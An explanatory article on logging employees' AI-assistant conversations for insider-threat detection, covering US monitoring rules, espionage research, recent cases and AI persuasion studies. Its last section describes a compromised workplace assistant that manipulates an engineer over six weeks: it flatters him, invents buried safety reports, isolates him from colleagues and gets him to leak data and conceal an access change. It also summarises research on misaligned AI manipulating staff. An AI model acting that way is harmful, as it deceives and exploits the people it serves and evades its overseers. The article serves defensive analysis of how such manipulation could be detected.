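# Logging Employees' AI Conversations to Detect Insider Threats

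## What insider-threat programs monitor and why AI conversations are now in question

An insider is anyone with authorised access to an organisation's information, systems or premises, whatever their intentions. Most insiders are employees, but contractors count too. An insider-threat program is the staff, rules and tools an organisation uses to find and respond to the few insiders who may leak documents, steal designs, sabotage equipment or spy. Many programs already record what people do on their work computers. People now also use those computers to talk to AI assistants such as ChatGPT, sometimes at length and sometimes about themselves, so program managers have to decide whether to record and search those conversations too.

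The US government defines insider threats broadly. The 2012 national policy, in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents*, covers harm that an insider does "wittingly or unwittingly". It therefore applies to an engineer tricked into giving an impostor a password as well as to a paid spy. The Pentagon uses a 2017 statute that also covers people who "once had" access and destructive acts such as physically harming a colleague. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which runs much of the Pentagon's security vetting, quotes that statute on its page *DOD Insider Threat Management and Analysis Center (DITMAC)*. Under these definitions, a program might search AI conversations for signs of carelessness, distress or outside influence as readily as for signs of a plot.

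### How a program handles a case

The fullest public account of insider-threat work is the *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) from the National Insider Threat Task Force (NITTF), the interagency body that writes standards for federal programs and assesses agencies against them. According to the guide, most of the work happens in a "hub", a team that receives records from the rest of the organisation.

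The hub first collects records from other offices. The security office sends foreign-travel reports, door-access records and, where the agency uses them, polygraph results. The IT department sends logons, print logs and records of removable drives. The personnel office sends job histories and disciplinary files, and NITTF's list of useful personnel records also includes payroll garnishments, equal-opportunity complaints, and substance-abuse and mental-health records. Monitoring software on the computers provides more data. If a hub receives most of these records, its analysts can learn a good deal about a person before they open an AI conversation.

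Nobody can read all of this, so analysts write rules, which NITTF calls triggers, and software applies them to the incoming data. When an event matches a rule, the software flags it for an analyst to review. The rules are designed to detect risk indicators, which are behaviours or circumstances that justify closer attention but don't prove wrongdoing. Copying a large folder to a USB drive late at night is a typical indicator.

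An analyst then reviews the flag. Suppose the person with the USB drive is moving to another site on Monday, and her supervisor had asked her to bring the files. The analyst finds the explanation in her personnel record and closes the flag. NITTF recommends using personnel data partly because a job title or transfer date can explain conduct that looks odd on a network log. If the analyst finds no explanation and the matter passes a set threshold, the hub opens a preliminary inquiry or asks trained investigators to open one.

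The next step depends on what the inquiry finds. Section 811 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1995 requires agencies to tell the FBI immediately of any sign that classified information may have reached a foreign power. Lesser matters go to the security office, the personnel office, the inspector general or the employee assistance program, which offers help such as counselling. A person in serious debt may need that help more than an interview with investigators. Within the Pentagon, hubs also report cases above certain thresholds to DITMAC, the department's central insider-threat office. According to DCSA, DITMAC recommends a response, the hub carries it out, and DITMAC tracks the case until it is resolved.

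NITTF also warns hubs against collecting too much data, because irrelevant material can hide important details and the patterns analysts are looking for. Anyone who proposes a new data source has to address that warning, especially for AI conversations, which would add a lot of text.

### Where the US government programs came from

The federal programs grew out of a leak by Chelsea Manning, an Army private who copied hundreds of thousands of classified documents and passed them to the website WikiLeaks. In October 2011, the year after Manning's arrest, President Barack Obama signed *Executive Order 13587* (Federal Register, 2011). The order requires every agency that operates or accesses classified computer networks to run a program to detect and prevent insider threats. It also created a task force and gave it a year to write binding minimum standards. The task force had to develop several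 practices, including "user audits and monitoring."

The activities the order directs may not be intended to deter or detect disclosures that whistleblower law protects. An employee who asks an AI assistant how to report fraud to an inspector general is preparing such a disclosure, but a crude rule about "leaking" could easily flag the conversation.

The White House announced the national policy and minimum standards in November 2012 but did not publish them, SecurityWeek reported at the time. They have since become public, and NITTF counts twenty-six standards. Agencies must be able to monitor user activity on all classified networks. According to NITTF, the standards do not specifically require monitoring of unclassified networks, but some programs do it anyway for the added context. Employees with security clearances must sign an agreement acknowledging that their activity on any agency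 network, classified or unclassified, is subject to monitoring and could be used against them in criminal, security or administrative proceedings. Banners on both kinds of network repeat the warning.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 117.7 Procedures* also requires companies that hold classified contracts to maintain a program to "gather, integrate, and report" relevant and available information about potential or actual insider threats. The program must be consistent with the 2011 order and the 2012 standards. DCSA's *ISL 2026-01* (2026), a letter to contractors dated 20 May, restates those minimum standards. DCSA assesses whether contractors meet them, and contractors must cover the program in their annual self-inspection.

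### User activity monitoring

In February 2014 the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security rules for the US government's most sensitive computers, issued a directive called CNSSD 504. It defines user activity monitoring (UAM) as the ability to watch and record what a particular person does, at any time and on any device that accesses US government information, to detect insider threats and support authorised investigations. Most security logging tracks a machine or a file rather than a person. The standards agency NIST gives practically the same definition of UAM in its glossary entry *user activity monitoring*.

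According to NITTF's *How CNSSD 504 Defines UAM*, an agency needs five minimum capabilities:

1. keystroke monitoring;
2. capture of full application content, "e.g., email, chat, data import, data export";
3. screen capture;
4. file shadowing, which means tracking a document even after someone renames or moves it;
5. attribution of all the collected data to a specific user.

NITTF's 2024 guide has the same first four but lists the ability to set triggers fifth. Outsiders cannot easily check which is right, because NITTF says it does not release the latest version of the directive to the public. The difference matters little in practice, since a program needs both.

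The second item names chat. In 2014 that presumably meant messages between people, since ChatGPT was more than eight years away. But a conversation with an AI assistant is also application content. Keystroke monitoring would also record what the employee types, and screen capture would record both sides. A computer with full UAM can therefore already record AI conversations. A program would have to add rules for picking out the ones that deserve an analyst's time.

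The Pentagon is supplying AI assistants for unclassified work, where the 2012 standards leave monitoring optional. On 31 August 2026 it added ChatGPT to the AI tools it approves for such work (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). The same day, ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the department's AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). CNSSD 504 goes somewhat further. According to NITTF, it requires UAM on every classified system and on unclassified systems that hold information about weapons or military operations. Whether it covers a given assistant depends on what the assistant's system contains.

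### Programs in ordinary companies

These orders don't apply to a company with no classified contracts. Such a company decides whether to have a program and what to record, within the limits of employment and privacy law. The main government advice is the *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA revised the guide in 2026 for the first time in six years and added concerns including manipulation by AI, according to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026).

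Corporate programs also tend to focus on careless staff and stolen passwords, which are everyday problems, rather than spies, who are rare in most industries. SecureWorld gives an example of carelessness from CISA, whose acting director uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT under a temporary exception to the rules. A security team would want to know about an upload like that even if it didn't suspect malice.

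Companies' methods overlap with the government's. The Intelligence and National Security Alliance (INSA), a trade group, describes software that learns each person's usual login habits, file access and communication patterns, and flags departures from them. It is harder to establish how common such programs are. DTEX's *Insider Risk Costs Hit $19.5M USD Per Year* (2026) announces a Ponemon Institute survey in which 63 per cent of organisations had a dedicated program. But every organisation surveyed had already suffered at least one serious insider event, so the share among companies in general could well be lower.

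### Whose account, and which record

"Logging AI conversations" can mean several things, depending on who holds the account and how much of the conversation the employer keeps.

An employer supplies and administers an enterprise account, while an employee holds a personal account directly with the provider, on any device. Dana, a hypothetical engineer at a radar manufacturer, uses an enterprise account when she asks the company's assistant to shorten a test report. She uses a personal account when she asks a chatbot she pays for herself whether she should resign. The chatbot account would still be personal if she opened it on her office laptop, although monitoring software on the laptop might then record what she typed.

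The employer can also choose how much of the afternoon's exchange to keep. A conversation log holds the text of Dana's request, the passages she pasted in, and the assistant's shorter version. Audit metadata records only that the conversation took place, for example that Dana used the assistant at 14:10 and attached one file from the radar project. An analyst could notice from the metadata that a sensitive file went into the assistant, but only the log would show that Dana also complained about her manager.

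Government agencies already deal with a version of this difference. They keep enterprise audit records, which list events such as logons, file deletions and print jobs. NITTF tells them that these records are not an adequate substitute for UAM, because ordinary auditing does not usually capture keystrokes, screens or file contents. An agency that follows this reasoning will lean towards logging full conversations. A company worried mainly about files leaving the company might find metadata sufficient.

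### The June 2026 bulletin

DITMAC's Behavioral Threat Analysis Center is a group of specialists that advises hubs on individual cases, drawing on behavioural science, counterintelligence, law enforcement and personnel management. In the June 2026 issue of its monthly bulletin, the centre told Pentagon programs to tune UAM to "concerning conversations with AI chatbots and companions". Companions are chatbots designed for friendship, romance or emotional support. Tuning UAM means writing triggers for it, so the advice amounts to flagging some of what employees say to an AI.

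The bulletin has no legal force. DCSA's *DITMAC releases new insider threat podcast, "Beyond the Bulletin"* (2025) describes the series as training and reference material for leaders and insider-threat professionals. Still, a hub manager would have reason to take the bulletin seriously, because it comes from the office that reviews the hubs' cases and assesses their programs.

The centre did not define "concerning", although the whole scheme depends on what that word covers. Asking a chatbot how to copy files without leaving a trace is close to evidence of preparation. Telling a companion that the job has become unbearable shows only unhappiness, which is common and usually harmless, so a trigger broad enough to catch it would also flag a great many other employees. The phrase also leaves unclear whose accounts it covers. Employers seldom supply companions, so most of those conversations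 presumably take place on personal accounts, and many on personal phones that a workplace UAM tool does not monitor.

The bulletin's cost figures do little to fill the gap. They come from the Ponemon survey published by DTEX, which sells UAM software. The survey put the average yearly loss from insider negligence at $10.3 million per organisation, up 17 per cent in a year, based on 13.8 negligent incidents at about $747,000 each. All 354 organisations surveyed had had a serious insider event. The figure may be a reasonable measure of what carelessness costs such organisations, but it doesn't cover espionage or sabotage, or show whether reading AI conversations would have prevented any of the losses. Of the organisations surveyed, 92 per cent said generative AI had changed how employees access and share information, but 13 per cent had formally built AI into their business strategy and 18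 per cent had fully integrated AI governance into their insider-risk programs. Those answers suggest that employers are behind on AI policy, which a company could fix without reading anyone's conversations.

A manager who follows the centre's advice therefore has to settle four questions that the bulletin leaves open: whether the program can record the relevant conversations, whether the law allows it, whether the logs would help analysts find insiders they would otherwise miss, and whether that benefit would justify the money, the analysts' time and the loss of staff trust.

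## What an employee's AI conversations could reveal

The June bulletin left programs to decide which conversations count as "concerning". An employee might paste in material she shouldn't have copied. She might ask for help with something that could be a step towards harming her employer. Or she might talk about her debts, her anger or her loyalties. All of these could interest an analyst, but the evidence for searching for some of them is much stronger than for others.

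### Mishandling, preparation and personal disclosure

Mishandling is the easiest to recognise. Dana, the radar engineer, has two pages of test results from a restricted project and a report due at five. She pastes the results into the chatbot she pays for herself and asks for a table. Security offices already look for behaviour like this. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) gives the example of learning that a colleague keeps classified material at home or in some other unauthorised place, and a personal chatbot account is one more such place. Dana was probably just in a hurry, but the program has a reason to find out about the paste whatever she meant by it, because it can't retrieve the test results from the chatbot company.

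Preparation is harder to judge. Suppose Dana asks the company's assistant which of the project's files a competitor would most like to have, and the assistant ranks them for her. In *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, Shaw and Sellers (2015) write that people seldom commit a hostile act without preparing for it, often by doing research, acquiring skills or rehearsing. Dana's question could be research of this kind, but the same question could come from an engineer whose manager has asked her to write the project's protection plan. An investigator couldn't tell which from the wording, but could find out by calling the manager.

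Employees may also tell an assistant about their personal lives. One evening Dana writes that she is three months behind on her mortgage and that her manager has taken credit for her antenna design. The assistant suggests a repayment plan and a talk with the personnel office. Another evening she writes that she feels more at home in the country her parents came from. Insider threat programs treat all three disclosures as indicators, under headings such as financial stress, disgruntlement and divided loyalties. The innocent explanation, which doesn't depend on any special facts about Dana's work, is that she is having a hard year and has nobody to talk to at ten at night, and that many people whose parents emigrated would say the same about home.

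Most of this would appear only in the conversation log. Even the test results would be missing from the audit metadata, because Dana pasted them as text instead of attaching a file.

### Personal troubles in past espionage cases

The argument for searching personal disclosures is that many spies had troubles of this kind before they began spying. Much of the public evidence comes from Herbig's study for the Pentagon's Defense Personnel and Security Research Center. She used published accounts to compare 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences between 1947 and 2015.

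Herbig found reports of trouble with debt in 68 of the 209 cases (33 per cent), and of marital problems, affairs and separations in roughly a tenth each. She describes a common pattern in which a problem grows into a crisis over some months, and then an event, such as another lawyer's bill in a divorce, prompts the person to act. Someone who talked to an AI during those months might leave a dated record of the growing crisis, which few personnel files would contain.

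The motives vary more. Among the 67 people who began spying in 1990 or later, money was a motive for 28 per cent, down from 41 and 45 per cent in the two earlier periods Herbig studied. Divided loyalties came second at 22 per cent. Disgruntlement and ingratiation, the wish to please someone, were nearly tied for third. A rule that flagged only disgruntlement would therefore miss most of these people.

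It is much harder to say how much any of these troubles raises the risk of spying. Herbig had no comparison group of employees who were in debt or getting divorced but never spied. If a third of all cleared staff had trouble with debt, the 33 per cent figure would not help a program pick out spies. The data are also patchy because they come mostly from print sources written after the events. Herbig warns that a lot went unreported, so the true figures could be higher. They could also be lower, because reporters who look for a motive after an arrest tend to find one.

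Colleagues seldom noticed a change in behaviour, or seldom mentioned it. Herbig found reports of radically different behaviour before the spying began for only 16 of the 209 spies. She notes that people dislike reporting their co-workers. In a 1994 poll sponsored by the research centre, respondents split evenly between reporting a rule-breaker immediately and first telling the person to stop.

A conversation log has the advantage of not depending on a colleague's willingness to speak up, though the centre's later research qualifies this a little. People in focus groups said they would report behaviour with a clear link to security, such as a colleague's contact with a foreign intelligence service. Drinking, absences and marital trouble have a weaker link to security, but are closer to what people confide in a chatbot.

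### The critical-path model

Shaw and Sellers arrange facts like these into a sequence called the critical path, which many insider-threat specialists now use. It starts with personal predispositions, such as a psychiatric condition, a history of breaking rules or ties to an adversary. Stressors follow, such as a bad performance review, a death in the family or money trouble. The person then behaves in concerning ways that others could notice, from arguing with colleagues to violating security rules. Finally, the organisation responds poorly, perhaps by ignoring the person or dismissing them abruptly. The risk grows as these factors accumulate, though well-judged help can take someone off the path at any point.

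In support of the model, Shaw and Sellers cite a 2010 study in which 92 per cent of insiders had at least one bad experience at work before they gave protected information to a foreign government. But the study's examples of a bad experience include a stressful workplace and trouble with colleagues, and most employees have probably had one or the other. More usefully, the study also found that 80 per cent of the offenders had already come to their organisation's attention through lateness, arguments, security violations or something similar.

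Dana's log would contain a stressor (the mortgage), a security violation (the pasted results) and possibly some planning (the question about competitors). An analyst who already had reason to worry about her could use the framework to weigh these together. This is close to what Shaw and Sellers recommend, since they offer the framework mainly for assessing employees who have already drawn attention. They also suggest using it to monitor people with particularly sensitive duties. They acknowledge that nobody has established how well such methods predict who will do harm.

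The director of a Pentagon research centre raises a similar doubt in the preface to *An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening* (2019), by Baweja, McGrath and colleagues, calling the critical path a descriptive framework, not a predictive one. Most of the relevant studies look back at known offenders, often one at a time, so they can't show how many other people went through the same things and did no harm. Shaw and Sellers themselves say only a small minority of people with the predispositions go on to act.

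Baweja and colleagues studied whether the Pentagon should give psychological tests to all its applicants and concluded that testing on that scale was premature. The nine experts they interviewed favoured testing more applicants, but not all of them. The same caution seems to apply to searching everyone's AI conversations for distress, which would also be a kind of psychological screening and would use evidence that nobody designed for the purpose.

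The model's last element is another reason for care. Shaw and Sellers describe a chief information officer who hacked his former company several years after it dismissed him. He said he did it because security staff had treated him in a rude and humiliating way. An employee might react just as badly if her employer challenged her over something she had told a chatbot in a conversation that felt private.

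### Whether insiders write differently

A program could also look for signs in the way people write, most obviously anger. In *How often is Employee Anger an Insider Risk I?*, Shaw, Payri and colleagues (2013) tested anger as a sign using emails from Enron, the energy company whose archive became public after its collapse. They built two scales for human readers to use. One measures negative feeling, including indirect forms such as sarcasm. The other measures signs of insider risk, such as preparations, a sense of victimhood or talk of breaking rules.

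About 20 per cent of a random sample of emails contained low-level negativity, but less than 4 per cent contained any sign of insider risk. Only 16.3 per cent of the negative emails also had a risk sign, so a rule that flagged every negative email would have been wrong about five times in six, even by the researchers' own scale. The rule would be even worse at finding actual insider threats, since most people whose emails contain a risk sign presumably never harm anyone.

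Anger was of some use as a clue. Every email with a risk sign also contained some negativity, and emails with stronger negativity were more likely to contain a risk sign. But Shaw and colleagues also mention that threat researchers distinguish "howlers", who vent and threaten, from "hunters", who plan carefully and give no warning. Hunters may be more dangerous. A search for anger would mostly find howlers, so a hunter's log would be informative only if the hunter had used the AI for the planning itself.

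Software has also performed poorly at this task. For *Sentiment Analysis Research*, behavioural scientists and insider-threat specialists at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, hand-coded a collection of 22,644 email threads from 1,086 people, then compared five text-analysis tools with the human coding. Too many of the tools' flags were wrong, and the tools missed too many real signs, to meet the needs of insider-threat programs. MITRE also found that experienced programs have little interest in general disgruntlement because it isn't specific enough.

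In *Detecting Insider Threats Through Language Change*, Taylor and colleagues (2013) tested their suspicion that leading a double life at work would affect the small words people use without thinking, a less obvious sign than anger. They paid 54 psychology students £50 each to spend six hours in a simulated police investigation into organised crime. The students worked in silent offices, so they exchanged information by email. After the first of four rounds, the researchers secretly approached 14 of them, chosen at random, and offered £20 to pass information to an outsider. All 14 agreed, and they got another task and another £20 in each of the remaining rounds.

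A word-counting program then sorted the words in everyone's emails into categories. In their first round as insiders, the 14 used about three more personal pronouns per hundred words than their co-workers, mainly "I" and "you". They also used more tentative words, such as "maybe", and more words like "ought" and "should". The researchers also write in their summary that insiders showed more negative emotion, but in the detailed results this difference was clear only in the round when the insiders received their first task, and it had gone by the last round.

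The researchers also measured how closely two people matched each other's style. For each of nine categories of function words, such as articles or prepositions, they calculated

matching = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b + 0.0001)

where *a* and *b* are the percentages of each person's words that fall in the category. The tiny number at the end only prevents division by zero. If articles make up 6 per cent of one person's words and 8 per cent of the other's, the score is 1 − 2/14, or about 0.86. The average over all nine categories gives the pair's overall score. Scores fell for everybody as the tasks got harder, but they fell faster for insiders.

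A statistical model combining all the measures from three rounds classified 92.6 per cent of the participants correctly, but labelling everyone innocent would have been correct for 74.1 per cent. Taylor and colleagues warn that they had too many measures for so few people, which may have inflated the accuracy. The model would need testing on new people before anyone relied on it. A quarter of the participants were insiders, a far higher share than any employer is likely to face.

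We also learn little about motives from the experiment. The insiders were students whom the researchers picked at random and paid, so they had an awkward secret but no particular grudge or debt. The style-matching score compares an insider with her teammates, but there are no teammates in a conversation with an AI assistant. Pronouns would also be a poor guide there, since people constantly write "I need" and "help me" when they ask an assistant to do something.

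The follow-up work is mixed. Martlew, Ball and colleagues (2025), in *Developing an 'Insider Language Index' as a composite measure*, analysed interviews held straight after the same simulation, in which insiders had an incentive to lie about what they had done, so their study is not an independent replication. The two papers also differ on the number of insiders. Martlew and colleagues count nine among the 54 interviewees, while Taylor and colleagues counted 14.

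Insiders again said "I" more often, at 9.1 per cent of their words against 5.3 per cent for the others. But the gap was wide even when they described the first round, which took place before anyone had recruited them, at 10.3 per cent against 5.2. The gap disappeared when they described the second round, in which they first passed on information. The difference may therefore reflect the strain of lying to an interviewer, or just something about those nine people, rather than insider activity.

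Watson, Taylor and colleagues (2017) found the opposite difference in emotion words. Their insiders used more positive words, but only in the round right after they became insiders, and only when they were under time pressure or had no hierarchy above them. Software set to look for negative words would have missed them.

A current language model can follow an argument through a long conversation and usually recognises sarcasm, so it would probably do better than a pronoun count, though it's hard to say how much better. MITRE points out that insider threat programs lack a body of text in which they know for certain who the harmful insiders were, a problem that better software doesn't solve. Without such text, a vendor can show that its model agrees with human analysts, but not that the model or the analysts are finding the right people.

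### Whether people tell machines more

AI conversations might still reveal more than email if people tell machines things they would keep from each other. Some experimental evidence supports this. In *It's Only a Computer* (Lucas et al., 2014), volunteers answered personal questions from an animated interviewer. Those who thought software was running the interviewer reported less fear of opening up and showed their sadness more freely than those who thought a person was operating it. Ho, Hancock and Miner (2018) found that people benefited about equally from confiding in what they took to be a chatbot or a person. Neither experiment involved employees talking on their employer's system.

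The volunteers in the 2014 experiment seem to have relaxed because they thought no human was watching, but an employee who clicks past a monitoring banner every morning has good reason to think someone is. Employees may therefore be most candid in personal accounts on their own phones, and guarded with the assistant whose logs the employer can read.

### Five recent cases

An AI log would probably have added little in the case of Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard. He shared classified documents in chat groups on Discord, a messaging platform, from 2022 until shortly before his arrest in April 2023. ChatGPT did not exist when he started. The Air Force's inspector general later found that members of his unit had seen him taking notes on classified intelligence and viewing material unrelated to his job. Supervisors had warned him about it, but some failed to report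 what they knew to security officials. Even if he had confided in an AI, the log would have been weaker evidence than what his unit already had and did too little about.

Nathan Laatsch, who worked in the insider-threat division of the Defense Intelligence Agency, pleaded guilty in August 2026 to trying to share classified information with a foreign government. The case began with a tip that someone had offered to share such information. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Intelligence agency employee pleads guilty to trying to share classified info* that Laatsch was allegedly disgruntled with the Trump administration, and that the FBI set up a dead drop, a hidden spot for passing material, to intercept what he was offering.

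If Laatsch had complained about the administration to an AI assistant at work, the log would have recorded a motive, but many government employees lawfully hold the same opinion. A member of an insider-threat team is also unlikely to discuss his plans on a system he knows his agency can monitor.

The case of Ian Brinksman shows how much records other than AI conversations can reveal. The FBI arrested Brinksman, a contractor who provided services to the CIA, on 23 October 2026 after a referral from the agency, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Government Contractor Arrested for Allegedly Leaking National Defense Information* (2026). Prosecutors charged him with leaking classified information to a journalist with whom he was romantically involved. The charge is unproven.

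The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *CIA contractor charged with leaking classified reports to journalist* (2026) summarises the FBI's affidavit. Investigators had at least five published articles that seemed to match classified reports. No more than six people had opened the journalist's page from the government facility between March and October. Brinksman, the contractor, was the only person investigators identified who had opened all five reports and all five articles. They could establish this by comparing records of who had opened the reports and who had opened the articles, without reading anything he had written.

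Investigators also had some of his writing. In a November 2025 email, Brinksman told a friend that he was helping a journalist he was dating launch a foreign-policy publication and found the work fulfilling. After the arrest, the email looks like part of a pattern, but at the time it would have looked like a man supporting his girlfriend. An analyst who found the same remark in an AI log would have had little reason to pursue it, beyond perhaps asking about undisclosed contact with a journalist, given his clearance.

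Politico reported in January 2026 that CISA's acting director had set off automated security warnings in the summer of 2025 by uploading contracting documents to ChatGPT. None of the documents was classified. The warnings exist to catch government material leaving federal networks, so they didn't depend on anyone reading his prompts. A full log would have shown what he wanted ChatGPT to do with the documents, which would have helped reviewers decide whether his exception to the rules covered it.

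Matthew Livelsberger, an Army Special Forces soldier on leave, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck that exploded outside a Las Vegas hotel on 1 January 2025. The explosion injured seven people. Police announced six days later that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives while planning the attack. Of the five cases, his has the clearest evidence of preparation in AI conversations. But there is no sign that he used an Army system, so an employer's log would probably have contained none of these conversations, and the AI provider was better placed than the Army to notice them.

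None of the first warnings in these five well-known cases came from a stored AI conversation. The CISA uploads come closest, but that warning came from tools that monitor outgoing files. Five cases can't rule out that some employer has caught an insider through a conversation log, and such an employer might well not disclose it. The cases do show that the first warning often comes from a colleague, a tip, or the leaked material itself.

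### Early warning and evidence afterwards

A log of an employee's AI conversations might help an insider-threat program spot a threat before any harm occurs, or help investigators once they suspect someone.

The best argument that logs could give early warning is that some insiders show signs of planning before they attack. Shaw and Sellers cite a 2005 Secret Service study of insider attacks in the financial sector, in which the planning was noticeable in 37 per cent of cases. Roughly one attack in three left signs of planning online. In 31 per cent of the attacks, somebody else, usually a co-worker, knew specifics of the insider's plans. Some of the people who once asked a colleague for help would presumably now ask an AI, and an employer that logged the conversation would have a record of a request that a co-worker might not have reported.

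Chelsea Manning's case shows how late such a record can come. In May 2010 Manning described the leaks to Adrian Lamo, a hacker, in a series of online chats. One message that Shaw and colleagues reproduce begins "i cant believe what im confessing to you". Lamo went to the authorities, and the Army arrested her. A plain confession that its reader reports is about as good as detection from text can get, but WikiLeaks already had the documents. Shaw and Sellers also list earlier signs, including a reprimand for posting a video of the inside of a secure facility, a violent reaction to counselling and a recommendation that the Army discharge her, all of which the Army had before the chats began.

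A log has fewer problems when it is used as evidence after an incident. Investigators know whose conversations to read and roughly which weeks matter, so they don't need a rule that can find one incriminating sentence among everyone's complaints. They could learn when someone formed a plan or, in a case of mishandling, exactly which pages went to an outside company. They could also use the log to clear someone. If it shows that Dana asked about competitors between two drafts of the protection plan, they can end the investigation.

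Keeping logs as evidence is less intrusive than using them for early warning, because the employer can leave them unread until it has a specific reason to open one. Early warning requires searching everybody's conversations all the time. The case for this constant searching is strongest for restricted material leaving the organisation, because the employer can act on the leak without guessing at anyone's motives. It is weaker for questions that could be preparation for wrongdoing, which an analyst can usually judge only with facts from outside the log. It is weakest for grievance and distress, because the research offers no reliable way to tell a future spy from an employee who is temporarily upset.

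## Conversations in which the AI does the persuading

In the cases so far, the employee already had a plan or a problem, and the AI was at most a tool or a listener. But an AI could also persuade an employee to do something they hadn't planned. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) describes how this might happen inside an AI company. A misaligned system, one that pursues a goal its developers or users don't share, tries to persuade staff to make decisions that serve its goal but harm the staff or the company. It might promise them a future reward, or convince them so completely that they argue its case in good faith.

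A well-behaved system could do the same if the wrong person controlled it. *Chatbot Honeypot*, a 2023 opinion piece in Scientific American, warned that a hostile actor could use companion apps to draw secrets out of lonely officials. An attacker might also alter the standing instructions of a company's own assistant. Specialists can overlook these risks. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) compares British insider-risk guidance with a safety case (a structured argument that an AI system is safe to use) that had left out malign influence by the AI over employees.

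A conversation log is more useful here than in the earlier cases because it contains the recruiter's words as well as the recruit's. When a human handler approaches a recruit in person, investigators usually have to piece the approach together from travel records, payments and whatever the recruit later admits. An AI makes its approach in writing, so the employer can search for the same approach in other people's conversations. This matters because a compromised workplace assistant talks to the whole staff.

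A transcript also helps undo the damage, since an employer without one wouldn't know which false claims to rebut. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers gave a fresh model the full record of each misleading conversation and had it rebut the false claims one by one.

### Six weeks with a compromised assistant

Suppose an attacker has altered the assistant at Dana's radar company. Her colleague Owen maintains the test database, has no debts and gets on well with his manager. He asks the assistant to fix a script. It does, and adds that his notes on false alarms are the best work it has seen from the team. A week later he mentions that his team lead doesn't think the false alarms are worth investigating. The assistant replies that the team lead probably can't follow the analysis, and suggests that Owen work through it with the assistant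 before raising it with anyone else.

In the third week, the assistant tells Owen that the fault could bring down an aircraft and that the company has buried two earlier reports about it. No such reports exist, but the assistant supplies dates and figures, and Owen asks what he can do. It first asks for only the column headings of one results table, then for forty rows the next week. In week six, it asks him to give an outside account access to the whole folder for an "independent check" and to leave the change out of the access register until the check is over. Owen agrees because he thinks he is preventing a crash.

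A reviewer who read only Owen's messages would find a conscientious man asking technical questions and becoming worried about safety. He might look like someone preparing a lawful whistleblower complaint. The assistant's messages are much stranger, though some are better evidence than others. Its praise is weak evidence because assistants flatter many people. Telling Owen to keep his colleagues out of it is more unusual, but an assistant might reasonably advise someone to prepare before a difficult meeting. The buried reports are a serious sign only if the reviewer knows they are invented. The request to hide a change from the access register is the clearest sign, since a workplace assistant has no good reason to make it, but it doesn't come until week six.

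Reading the messages in order might give an earlier warning. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) models conversations in which people and chatbots endorsed delusional beliefs. The chatbot's influence on the person was still detectable nine messages later, while the person's influence on the chatbot was detectable for only four. Software that scored each of the assistant's messages separately would miss any effect that built up over several messages.

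### Screening only the assistant's turns

A program could scan only the assistant's side of the conversation, and an analyst would open the employee's side only if a flag gave a reason to. Nobody would then score Dana's remarks about her mortgage for signs of distress. The rules would flag things an assistant should never do, such as asking for a password, discouraging someone from consulting colleagues or proposing to conceal something. These targets are narrower than "disgruntlement", so they should catch fewer harmless conversations, but a program would have to measure that before relying on it.

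The method still exposes some of employees' private information, because assistants repeat what people tell them. A reply that sympathises about three missed mortgage payments reveals the missed payments. The software can also misread a reply when it doesn't have the question. For example, advice on hiding a change from the access register might be part of a training exercise that the security team asked for.

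Checking only the assistant's turns would also miss many plans that begin with the employee. If Dana asked for help copying restricted files and the assistant politely refused, its side might contain nothing worth flagging. The assistant's turns also wouldn't reliably show whether Owen did what it asked. Catching employees' own plans would require logging both sides, with the difficulties of interpreting them.

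Monitoring software may also miss false factual claims. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) describes a preliminary test in which some language models gave honest or manipulative advice and others judged it. The judges were good at spotting manipulation on matters of opinion, but on factual questions they generally needed the source documents to spot it. Software would probably not flag the assistant's story about buried reports unless it could also search the company's report archive.

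### Experiments on persuasion

The largest experiments suggest that much of AI's persuasive effect comes from facts, or claims that sound like facts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of about nine minutes. In the average condition, they moved 9.4 points further towards the model's position than people who had no persuasive conversation. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points.

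Telling a model to use plenty of facts and evidence worked better than telling it to use stories or moral appeals. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. In the most persuasive combinations, about 30 per cent of the checkable claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average. A rule designed to detect flattery could therefore miss an assistant that persuades with a large amount of dubious evidence. Levy and colleagues' judges also missed this kind of manipulation when they had no sources.

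*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people across 18,978 conversations. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In a separate test, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. AI's advantage over debaters disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and message length.

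Participants were also poor at noticing when their partner was misleading them. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt their partner had lied, so an employer can't count on someone in Owen's position to report the assistant.

Recruiting a spy takes more than changing someone's opinion, because the person also has to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues tested whether AI could get people to sign real petitions under their own names. The AI raised signing rates by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other, with 14,779 participants in total. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already sympathised with the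 cause, so an AI looking for recruits might do better with sympathetic employees than with opponents.

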